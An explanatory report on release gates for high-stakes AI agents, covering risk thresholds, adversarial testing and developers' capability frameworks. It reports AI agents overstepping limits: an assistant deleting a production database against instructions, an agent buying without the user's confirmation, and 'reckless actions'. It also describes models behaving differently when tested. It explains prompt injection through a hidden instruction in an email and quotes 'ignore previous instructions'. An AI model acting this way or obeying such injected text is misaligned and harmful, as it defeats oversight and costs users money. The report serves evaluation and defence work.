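# Release gates for high-stakes and autonomous AI: thresholds, adversarial testing and audit before deployment

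## What a release gate is and what it decides

A release gate is a point at which an organisation uses stated criteria to decide whether to release an AI system, release it with restrictions or hold it back. Testers attack the system and measure how it behaves, the organisation compares the results with a required level, and someone with the authority to decide makes the decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "deployment decision protocols" for rules that determine whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. In *Manage*, part of its playbook on AI risk, the US standards agency NIST asks whether the system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed.

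Release gates matter most where mistakes can do serious harm and nobody checks the output before it takes effect. Both are often true of agents, which are AI systems that act over several steps through tools such as a browser, code or a payment system. A flaw that makes a chatbot give a customer a wrong answer may make an agent send money before anyone can catch the mistake.

### The parts of a gate

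Suppose a retailer wants an agent to read customers' emails and issue refunds. The retailer first has to specify the system and version it is testing, which means the model, its instructions and its tools. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, after the provider silently updates the model. A company that passed the agent on Monday is now running a version it has never tested. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends explicit version numbers for the whole stack for similar reasons.

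A result also holds only for the intended use. If an agent was tested issuing refunds of up to €50, with a clerk approving each one, the result doesn't cover issuing refunds of any size without approval. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

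The trust threshold, or threshold for short, is the level of evidence or performance that the system must reach to pass. It can be a single number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criterion that the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in biology and chemistry. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing the minimum results before the test runs begin. This is sound advice, since a team that sees the score first will be tempted to set the threshold just below it. AI developers also use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (at hacking, say) at which a model must have stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or harm of misuse or unwanted action, such as a refusal, a filter, monitoring or a limit on permissions.

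The next step is adversarial testing, in which people or programs, called the red team, try to make the system fail. Against the refund agent they would certainly try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email with a line in white text telling it to refund €5,000. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden outcome. This figure is almost meaningless unless the attacker and the number of tries are stated, because an attacker with a thousand tries will get further than an attacker with one. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when they do.

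The release decision then needs an owner, a named person who can refuse release and who answers for the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The owner may ask for a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use) or choose a staged release, which widens access or autonomy in steps, with a decision at each. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) sorts agents into four bands: blocked, not ready, ready with caveats, and ready. Bousetouane works for a vendor, ProofAgent.ai, and the paper's scoring index is the vendor's own. Two of the paper's rules make sense whatever one thinks of the index. Certain defects, such as a breach of tool permissions, block release however good the average score is. Missing evidence also blocks release, so a team cannot pass by skipping an awkward test.

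The last part of a release gate is a record of what the testers ran, what happened, who decided and why. Developers of large models publish part of this record as a system card, which reports the tests and safeguards behind a release. The unpublished part may be more useful. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran a benchmark's own grading code on agents' saved output from 108 tasks of professional work. Some recorded passes scored zero, which the researchers could discover only because the output had been kept.

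### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

Ordinary software tests assume that the same input always gives the same output, and that one run therefore settles whether the program passes. Bhardwaj argues that both assumptions fail for agents, whose success or failure on a single run may be due to chance. Bhardwaj's test instead asks whether the probability of an acceptable output is at least a threshold, θ, and allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The gate can then deploy the agent, block it or refer the case to a human reviewer. The inconclusive verdict is the valuable addition, because it keeps a team from mistaking too few tests for evidence that there is no problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives similar advice in its checklist for companies, which bases acceptance criteria on whole runs or the spread of outcomes rather than a single output.

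An agent's scores can vary widely between runs of the same task. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agent configurations on their 108 tasks, five times each under identical conditions, and sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of tasks landed in more than one band. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero on every model that allows it. Agents built on 15 models still gave inconsistent outcomes over five runs, which the researchers attributed to factors such as arithmetic rounding and server load. These were broad benchmarks, and an agent with a narrow job may well be more consistent, but its owner would have to run it repeatedly to find out.

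Running an agent repeatedly doesn't test how it handles hostile users. Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from their measurements, so an agent could score perfectly on consistency and still be easy to manipulate. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, though the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them. "No successful attacks" is therefore a strange threshold to set for a model facing that many determined people.

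A developer cannot simply patch prompt injection either. In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, a stranger types commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed it by making the database keep commands and data apart. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such fix may ever exist for language models. He explains that a model has no separate channels for instructions and data, only one stream of text from which it predicts what comes next. A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" fails because an attacker can rephrase the request endlessly. A fixed list of known attacks becomes outdated for the same reason. CAISI concluded from its hijacking experiments that evaluations need to be adaptive, because new red-teaming can reveal weaknesses in systems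 that already resist the old attacks.

### Testing a model and testing a system

A model is the trained network alone, while a system also includes the model's instructions, memory, tools, permissions and safeguards, and the people who oversee it. Qi and colleagues argue that test results apply to the whole system, because the same model can pose different risks when its tools or approval process change.

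Testing only the refund agent's model would miss both safeguards and weaknesses in the rest of the system. If the payment software blocks any refund above €50, no email can make the agent issue a €5,000 refund, however easily the model is fooled. But a careless engineer might also have given the agent access to the whole customer database. David C recommends that designers assume the model will be fooled and work out what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. Safeguards outside the model, written as ordinary fixed rules, then limit the damage. If the remaining risk is still too high, the job may be unsuitable for a language model, and the release should be held.

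The distinction between testing an AI component and testing the larger system around it predates agents. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, makes this distinction and notes that the way engineers join the component to the system can make attacks easier or harder. It also warns that attacks on the surrounding software and networks may be a bigger risk than attacks on the AI itself.

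### Internal use, limited release and general release

One model may need to pass several gates, because the decision depends on who gets access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from the most advanced models' hacking abilities under different release conditions, as of June 2026. The estimate for public access was above the proposed acceptable range, and only the estimate for internal use was clearly below it. Limiting access to vetted customers could be sufficient, but only if independent audits showed that identity checks, monitoring and other controls work as well as they need to. The paper's dollar figures are illustrative, but it is useful for showing that a gate decides whether a model is safe enough for particular users under particular controls.

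A developer can act on such an answer by releasing two systems. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first offered Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners and sold Claude Fable 5, a version with extra precautions, to the public.

The gate before internal use is the easiest to forget. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as a provider making a model or system available within its own organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the internal copy often runs in a different configuration, with privileged access and on high-stakes work, while outsiders see little of it. Most legal duties for AI begin only at external release, whereas drug companies must send the US regulator their trial protocols before testing starts.

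The low estimate for internal use covers harm from hacking, which falls as fewer people get access. It does not cover an agent acting recklessly on its developer's own network, a risk that keeping the public out does not reduce. Anthropic seems to have considered this risk with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Its system card highlights "rare, highly-capable reckless actions" and describes an alignment assessment (a check for unwanted behaviour by the model itself) done before internal use. Staff got access on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review. Anthropic later released the model outside the company, but only to partners working on cyber defence.

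### False pass and false block

A gate can fail by releasing a system that does not meet the threshold (a false pass) or by holding back one that does (a false block).

False passes make the news. Rabanser and colleagues list an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against instructions, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They write that internal assessments had judged the agent capable in each case. It is unclear whether those assessments amounted to a gate.

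False blocks are harder to spot, because an unreleased system has no incidents and no satisfied users. GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019, may be an example. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it harmless in hindsight, but also calls the concern at the time "highly reasonable". Both judgments can be true, because the owner of a gate decides on the evidence available then.

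A release gate can eliminate false passes by never releasing anything. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) makes this point about automated workflows that generate an answer, check it and then either release it or abstain. On tasks where the workflow should have abstained, a simple rule based on the entropy of the outputs (a measure of uncertainty) released an answer 77% of the time, and one based on their stability did so 23% of the time. The paper's own rule released no answers on those tasks, but it also withheld answers on 23% of the tasks that the workflow could solve.

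Some arithmetic shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose the retailer's threshold is 90% of refund cases handled correctly. One candidate agent truly gets 80% right and should fail. Another gets 95% right and should pass. The retailer cannot see those rates, only a count of successes in a test. If the runs are independent, the errors come out like this:

| Rule for passing | Chance that the 80% agent passes (false pass) | Chance that the 95% agent fails (false block) |
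|---|---|---|
| At least 18 of 20 runs correct | 21% | 8% |
| At least 19 of 20 | 7% | 26% |
| All 20 | 1% | 64% |
| At least 90 of 100 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

With 20 runs, a stricter rule reduces one error only by increasing the other, but with 100 runs both nearly disappear. However, Bhardwaj estimates that a single check of 50 scenarios, at 100 runs each, costs $25,000 to $75,000 with the most advanced models.

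Running a test more times also does not help if the test cannot tell good work from bad. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* used a pool of 170 hard-to-spot wrong outputs, and 24 of them had perfect scores on the checks visible to the workflow, so no threshold on that score would have kept them out. When evidence stays limited, the owner has to choose which error to risk. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets the required evidence by weighing the harm of releasing an unsafe model against the harm of needless delay, so higher stakes require more evidence.

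### Where release gates come from

Older fields mostly learned to do this through failure. According to Kaur, early drug approvals treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators came to require trials large enough to detect the harm in question, with the plan filed beforehand. Aviation systems must meet certification requirements before they enter service, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Aviation regulators also require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, which today's AI agents do not do. Weapons testing added the problem of hostile users. The National Academies quote a US defence directive of January 2023 that requires autonomous weapons to be tested in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action".

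Software companies automated their release gates. Each change to the code now triggers a batch of tests, sometimes several times a day, and a failure stops the release. AI developers made public commitments later. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and to deploy only if they judge that residual risk stays below those thresholds. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and other trusted parties.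 A company may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the intended setting, as long as it is possible to assess whether the model has crossed it.

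## How a threshold is set

An organisation can base a threshold on the loss it is willing to bear, how well people or an earlier system do the same job, a legal duty, or expert judgement. Starting from the loss requires the most numbers, but it makes clearest which assumptions matter.

### Working back from a tolerable loss

Suppose the retailer's refund agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and 1% of them are attacks, which makes 100 attacks. Each successful attack costs $5,000, and the retailer will bear $10,000 a month. If every attack succeeded, it would lose $500,000. The highest attack success rate it can allow is therefore

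10,000 / (100 × 5,000) = 2%,

or two successful attacks a month.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) generalises this calculation. The expected annual loss is L = N × q × (1 − d) × l, where N is the number of actions a year, q the share that are unsafe, d the share of unsafe actions that the controls stop, and l the loss from each one that gets through. If the organisation will accept an annual loss of up to A, the controls must stop at least 1 − A/(N × q × l) of the unsafe actions. For the refund agent that is 98%, which matches the 2% threshold because the remaining 2% get through.

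The answer depends heavily on two numbers that the retailer can only guess before launch:

| Attacks as a share of tasks | Loss per successful attack | Allowed attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | 2% |
| 10% | $5,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | 20% |
| 1% | $50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | $500 | 20% |
| 10% | $50,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | $500 | No limit (10 attacks cost at most $5,000) |

If either guess is off by a factor of ten, so is the threshold. Stricter thresholds are also harder to verify. Even a 2% threshold takes about 150 attacks, all unsuccessful, to confirm with 95% confidence.

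The number of cases matters just as much, so passing in a small pilot doesn't mean a system would pass at full launch. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* describes a hypothetical system in which 1% of cases involve an unsafe action, each unsafe action that isn't stopped costs $200, and the organisation will accept losses of $300,000 a year. Staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe actions they see. At 400 cases a day, the system would pass with no review at all. At 1,000 cases a day, the controls would have to stop 59% of unsafe actions, but reviewing 600 cases at random would stop only 51%. At 10,000 cases a day, the controls would have to stop 96%, and the same reviewers would stop 5%.

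The formula also treats the share of attacks as fixed, although attackers respond to what works. The same paper calculates ordinary mistakes and deliberate abuse separately, and adds a formula for when abuse stops being profitable. An attacker who gains G from a successful attack, pays a penalty C if caught and could earn T honestly will attack only if the chance of detection is below (G − T)/(G + C). Someone who stands to gain $5,000, has no honest alternative and faces a $5,000 penalty gives up once the chance of detection reaches 50%. Without the penalty, the same person keeps trying until detection is certain. An anonymous stranger sending emails is much closer to the second case, so the retailer shouldn't count on good detection to reduce the number of attacks.

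The loss per attack varies too. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to simulated payment, shopping and work apps, then had a language model play a con artist who tried to talk them into sending money or revealing private information. On the Chinese-language tasks, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6-Plus gave in about equally often, 75.0% and 75.6% of the time. But the average loss per task was ¥1,737 for DeepSeek-v4 and ¥3,094 for Qwen3.6-Plus, so a threshold on the attack success rate alone would miss most of the difference between them. Results also depended on the type of attack. When the con artist added prompt injection, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% to 68.8%, while the rate against Opus-4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%. The retailer therefore has to state which kinds of attack its 2% covers.

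Insurers face the same shortage of data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calculates expected loss from severity, probability and usage. Red teaming helps estimate severity by showing how bad the worst failures can get. Probability is harder to estimate because the tables of past claims that insurers normally use do not yet exist for AI, and they would go out of date quickly.

Even with perfect data, an expected loss is only an average. If the refund agent's true rate is exactly 2%, the retailer will have three or more successful attacks in about one month in three, and will exceed its $10,000 limit in those months. The agent would need a rate of about 0.8% to keep such months to one in twenty. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) notes that expected loss is standard in security economics but gives only a lower bound on the cost to organisations with standard risk preferences,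 which give large losses more weight than an average does.

Some regulators build this dislike into the threshold. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). If the retailer applied that rule to financial losses, it would allow an attack that costs it $50,000 a success rate of 0.02% instead of the 0.2% in the table.

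How sure the gate's owner must be before releasing a system can also depend on how much worse a false pass would be than a false block. Kaur expresses this as a ratio, L (a different L from the loss above). The owner should release only if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to L. If a false pass would be 100 times as bad as a false block, the owner needs to be about 99% sure that the system is safe. An owner who begins with even odds needs test results at least 100 times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one.

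### Comparing with people or an earlier system

A company that cannot estimate losses can ask whether the agent does at least as well as the people who do the job now. If the retailer's clerks pay out on 3% of fraudulent requests, 3% is an obvious candidate for the threshold. Customers and managers can easily understand this comparison. Regulators and carmakers argue over a similar baseline, the human driver, for self-driving cars.

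However, the retailer still has to choose which humans to compare the agent with. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) asks whether an AI system should match the average person or the best one. Their accuracy can differ widely, and the retailer may never have measured either. Even an agent that matches the clerks in a test could lose more money than they do, because a trick that fools one tired clerk may not work on the next, while a trick that fools the agent will probably work again, and attackers can share it.

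The other common baseline is an earlier system. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers often use a looser version called marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk at some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

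Comparing a model with its predecessor works well for catching an update that has made an agent worse, but it is a poor limit on total risk because the baseline moves. If each new model may add 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk is 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though every release passed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with existing models a "slippery slope" and warns that it could lead to exponential growth in risk. A fixed baseline, such as the world before any of these models existed, avoids the problem, though it becomes harder to estimate every year.

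*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage increase, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Legal duties

A company cannot relax a legal duty when a launch is late. The duty also applies to competitors, so a careful company doesn't lose business by complying.

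The law often requires a threshold without setting one. The EU's AI Act has an accuracy requirement, but *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* points out how much a developer must decide before testing against it, including whether the system must reach the threshold for every relevant group of people or only overall, and how much of the margin of error must lie above the threshold. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to specify their own measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk.

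Older industries have numerical thresholds for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the British nuclear regulator, which considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, many industries require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that dates from a British law of 1974. A company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

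ALARP can require further risk reduction even after a system meets its threshold. Suppose the refund agent meets its 2% threshold and loses $10,000 a month, and a confirmation step costing $500 a month would halve that loss. The expected-loss threshold allows the retailer to skip the step, but ALARP requires it. Critics cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* say the principle is vague, causes harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

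*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reviewed several industries and found that regulators set limits in three main ways: by looking at the risks people already accept, such as driving; by copying other industries; and by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, which may explain why so many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They don't agree on accidents that kill 1,000 people, for which the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Some of that spread comes from the different activities covered, but a factor of 100,000 suggests that nobody has found the correct value.

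Few regulators have systematically weighed costs against benefits, though doing so sounds more rigorous. The shipping industry is an exception. It used aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. This method would work poorly for AI because revenue leaves out benefits such as scientific advances.

### Expert judgement

When there is no loss data, useful baseline or number set by law, the threshold has to rest on expert estimates. Experts can consider attacks that have never happened and so don't appear in records of past losses. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes their judgement as less reliable than incident data, and a company that wants to launch has an incentive to choose experts who give low estimates of risk.

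Several precautions can make risk estimates more reliable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical rates and case studies, then has a specialist in the relevant field review each scenario. To test the review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. Any company could easily run the same test to find out whether its experts would approve invented figures, in which case their review offers little protection. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests splitting a risk into steps and asking different people about each. Someone who estimates only how likely an attacker is to obtain a pathogen knows less about which answer would allow the launch.

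Experts can also add a safety margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, to allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that miss some of what it can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers often omit the margin. For the refund agent, a margin might mean aiming for 1% in tests to be fairly confident of 2% in use, though the choice of 1% would also be a judgement.

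### Why a single trust score can hide a severe failure

An organisation that measures security, accuracy, speed and record-keeping ends up with several thresholds. Combining the measures into a weighted average would let a strength in one area offset a failure in another. Suppose security counts for 20% of a score out of 100. An agent with zero for security and full marks for everything else gets 80, while an agent with 70 on every measure gets 70 and ranks lower. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that such a reversal is possible for any weighted average of two or more measures, as long as each has some weight. It concludes that a combined score may be used to rank systems that have already met the requirements, but not to show that they have met them.

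*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) combines ten measures into a "Composite Trust Score" in which security counts for 8%. By the weights alone, an agent that scored 0 on security and 100 on every other measure would get 92, above the 80.6 that GPT-5 averaged in the paper's tests. To prevent this, the researchers cap the total at 30 whenever security or either of two other measures falls below 30.

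The cap catches that agent but not every dangerous one. AgentAudit's security score is itself an average over six kinds of attack. The kind the retailer is worried about, indirect prompt injection (such as a hidden line in an email), makes up 15% of it. An agent that fell for every such attack and resisted the other five kinds would score 85 for security, far too high to trigger the cap. Its score for keeping to the user's instructions would also drop, but that measure has no cap. Even if that score dropped to zero, the total would be about 84 with perfect scores on the remaining measures.

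*One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a weighted sum preserves a veto only if the pass mark is higher than the best total an agent can reach with a zero on any one measure. With AgentAudit's weights and no cap, the pass mark would have to be above 94, because the lightest measure counts for 6%. That mark would also reject an agent that scored 93 on every measure, and setting a separate limit for each measure is simpler.

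Combining probability with severity doesn't solve the problem either. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by its severity and subtracting the result from 1, where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one 1. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this kind of reason, and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint.

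### Hard caps first, usefulness last

Qi and colleagues propose a template that sets thresholds in a fixed order. An organisation first places hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, then minimum levels of auditability. Only within those limits does it optimise for success, speed and cost, so an agent can't make up for a dangerous failure by being useful. Their main metrics fit the template like this:

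| Role | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Catastrophic event rate | Share of runs that cause unacceptable harm |
| Cap | Constraint violation rate | How often single steps break a hard rule, policy or tool permission |
| Cap | Attack success rate | How often attacks such as prompt injection work |
| Cap | Leakage | Disclosure of secrets or private data |
| Minimum | Decision coverage rate | Share of actions with a complete record |
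| Minimum | Compliance verification rate | Share that an outsider can check against the rules |
| Optimise | Success rate, delay and cost | How useful the agent is |

The survey's list also covers honesty, fairness, the quality of explanations and how reliably a person can interrupt the agent. Its metrics cover both whole runs and single steps because a good result can hide a bad step. If the refund agent opens another customer's file and then pays the right amount, the run counts as a success even though one of its steps was a violation.

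Qi and colleagues then match the metrics to the setting in which the agent is tested:

| Gate | Setting | Requirements | Also measured, for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Replays of known incidents and reference runs | Nothing worse on top-priority cases, no violations in policy tests | Completeness of records, coverage of the test set |
| Stress test | Simulations, isolated test environments and red teaming | Catastrophic event rate and attack success rate below their limits, no severe leaks | Spread of safety scores, results on unusual cases, delay |
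| Canary | Real inputs with actions blocked, or a small share of live traffic | Few anomalies, automatic return to the old version after a violation | User feedback, human interventions, cost |

The retailer's 2% limit would apply to the attack success rate in the stress test. Qi and colleagues advise against averaging stress-test results with results from ordinary tasks. 100 attacks would have little effect on an average that also included 9,900 harmless emails.

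As a rule of thumb for safety-critical uses, they suggest a catastrophic event rate below 0.1% on a set of high-risk scenarios and close to zero violations of hard rules. They attribute these figures to the practice of "many teams" and do not derive them, so the 0.1% is best read as expert judgement. The limit's effect also depends heavily on what the 0.1% is a share of. If the retailer counted a $5,000 theft as catastrophic and applied the limit to all 10,000 tasks, it would permit ten thefts a month, or $50,000, five times what it can bear. If it applied the limit only to the 100 attacks, it would permit one theft every ten months.

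Some risk managers would object to any hard cap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes an established principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if the organisation has reduced other risks by at least as much. The paper leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole AI model unacceptable. Such a trade seems reasonable when the same people bear both risks, but it is harder to defend when a company offsets a new risk to its customers' data by cutting its own fraud losses.

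### Matching the criteria to autonomy, domain and scope

No single set of thresholds suits every agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts a higher failure rate where the possible harm is minor and recommends more and stronger controls where the stakes are high, so the same failure can justify different controls in two deployments.

A meeting of researchers, AI companies and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing agents. Under the principle of "validated deployment", the criteria for release depend on how autonomous the agent is, how sensitive its field is and what it can do. The company that deploys the agent sets these criteria for its own context, including when to widen or restrict the agent's autonomy. The developer builds the means of testing, and outside evaluators check the results in realistic environments. The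 principle also calls for criteria for updating and withdrawing an agent.

The refund agent example shows how much each factor, starting with autonomy, can change the threshold. If a clerk reviews every refund and catches 90% of the fraudulent ones, only a tenth of the agent's mistakes cost money, and the allowed attack success rate rises from 2% to 20%. The higher limit depends on the clerk still paying attention after 500 emails.

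Scope has an even larger effect. With a $50 limit in the payment software, the retailer loses at most $5,000 if 100 attacks all succeed, which it can bear. For a company that can't get its agent below 2%, this may be the cheapest way to pass the gate. The limit doesn't stop the agent from revealing a customer's address, so that risk needs its own cap.

Expected loss is not a suitable basis for a threshold in every domain. A hospital whose agent handles prescriptions could calculate it, but would have to put a price on a patient's injury. A hard cap, a legal limit or a comparison with pharmacists is easier for the hospital to defend.

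### Whose risk counts

In the refund example, the retailer was risking its own $10,000, which it was entitled to do. With most high-stakes thresholds, part of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. In *The Threshold Problem*, the writer Luise Freese (2026) objects that thresholds make a political decision look like a calculation. She argues that a 1% chance of catastrophe looks small as a number but not to those who would suffer it, and that whoever calculates the risk may lose billions by stopping.

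She is right that arithmetic cannot settle this, because each method above involves a choice about whose losses to count. The expected-loss formula leaves out a stolen address unless somebody assigns a loss to it. Using a human baseline means assuming that today's level of harm is acceptable, and expert judgement depends on who picks the experts.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* grants that these judgements are hard, and harder for a whole society to agree on than for one person to make. But companies already make them implicitly whenever they decide to release a model. A company that states no number is still making the judgement, but others will find it harder to see. If the retailer publishes its 2%, a customer can ask why the calculation left out stolen data. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* similarly favours thresholds that are "defensible, testable" and tied to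 measurable probabilities of harm.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer a score of 20% for defining its risk tolerance. The developer counts thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, as severe harm, but does not state how likely such harm may be before it considers the risk too high. The reviewers could criticise this omission, but they could not dispute the limit itself because the developer had not given one.

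*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that a fixed numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk, and suggests that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. It would also prefer regulators to set the limits, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies when the harm falls on others. Freese's complaint is partly about who chooses the number, so having regulators set it goes further towards answering her than an explicit number alone.

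## Capability thresholds in AI developers' policies

The owner of the refund agent can at least guess how many attacks to expect and what each would cost. A company training a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) has no such figures for the harms it fears most, such as a terrorist using the model to make a biological weapon. The leading developers therefore mostly set thresholds by what a model can do. Under their policies, if a model reaches a stated dangerous ability, stated safeguards must be in place before training continues or before release.

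Capability thresholds replace a question nobody can answer well, how likely a catastrophe is, with one that tests can partly answer, whether a model has a given capability. They also let a company commit to safeguards years before it needs them, when making the commitment is easy. Keeping it is harder once a model is close to the threshold and competitors are close behind.

An if-then rule needs a defined capability, a test for it, a set of safeguards and a deadline. Without a test, the developer can keep arguing that its model hasn't crossed the threshold, and a rule that specifies no safeguards can only require the developer to stop.

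Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, an ability must be measurable and could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from this version because it did not fit the criteria.

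Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself when connected to laboratory tools |
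| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

The cybersecurity criteria matter most at present because they are the ones a model has met at the Critical level. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating both discovering and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

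There are also two ways for a model to be Critical. It may be able, with tools but without human guidance, to develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Or, if somebody gives it nothing more than a broad objective, it may be able to plan a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" and carry it out from start to finish.

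None of these phrases contains a number. "Many" could mean five systems or fifty, so two honest evaluators could disagree about the same results. OpenAI has at least treated doubt as a reason to act. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that OpenAI tightened controls on its upcoming model Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and *Path to Astra* describes it as the first model OpenAI has designated Critical.

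The safeguards OpenAI must have for a model rated High depend on the category. All three categories require security controls of a High standard, which are meant to stop theft and tampering. A High rating in biology and chemistry also requires safeguards against misuse before external release. A High rating in cybersecurity requires both of these, plus safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls.

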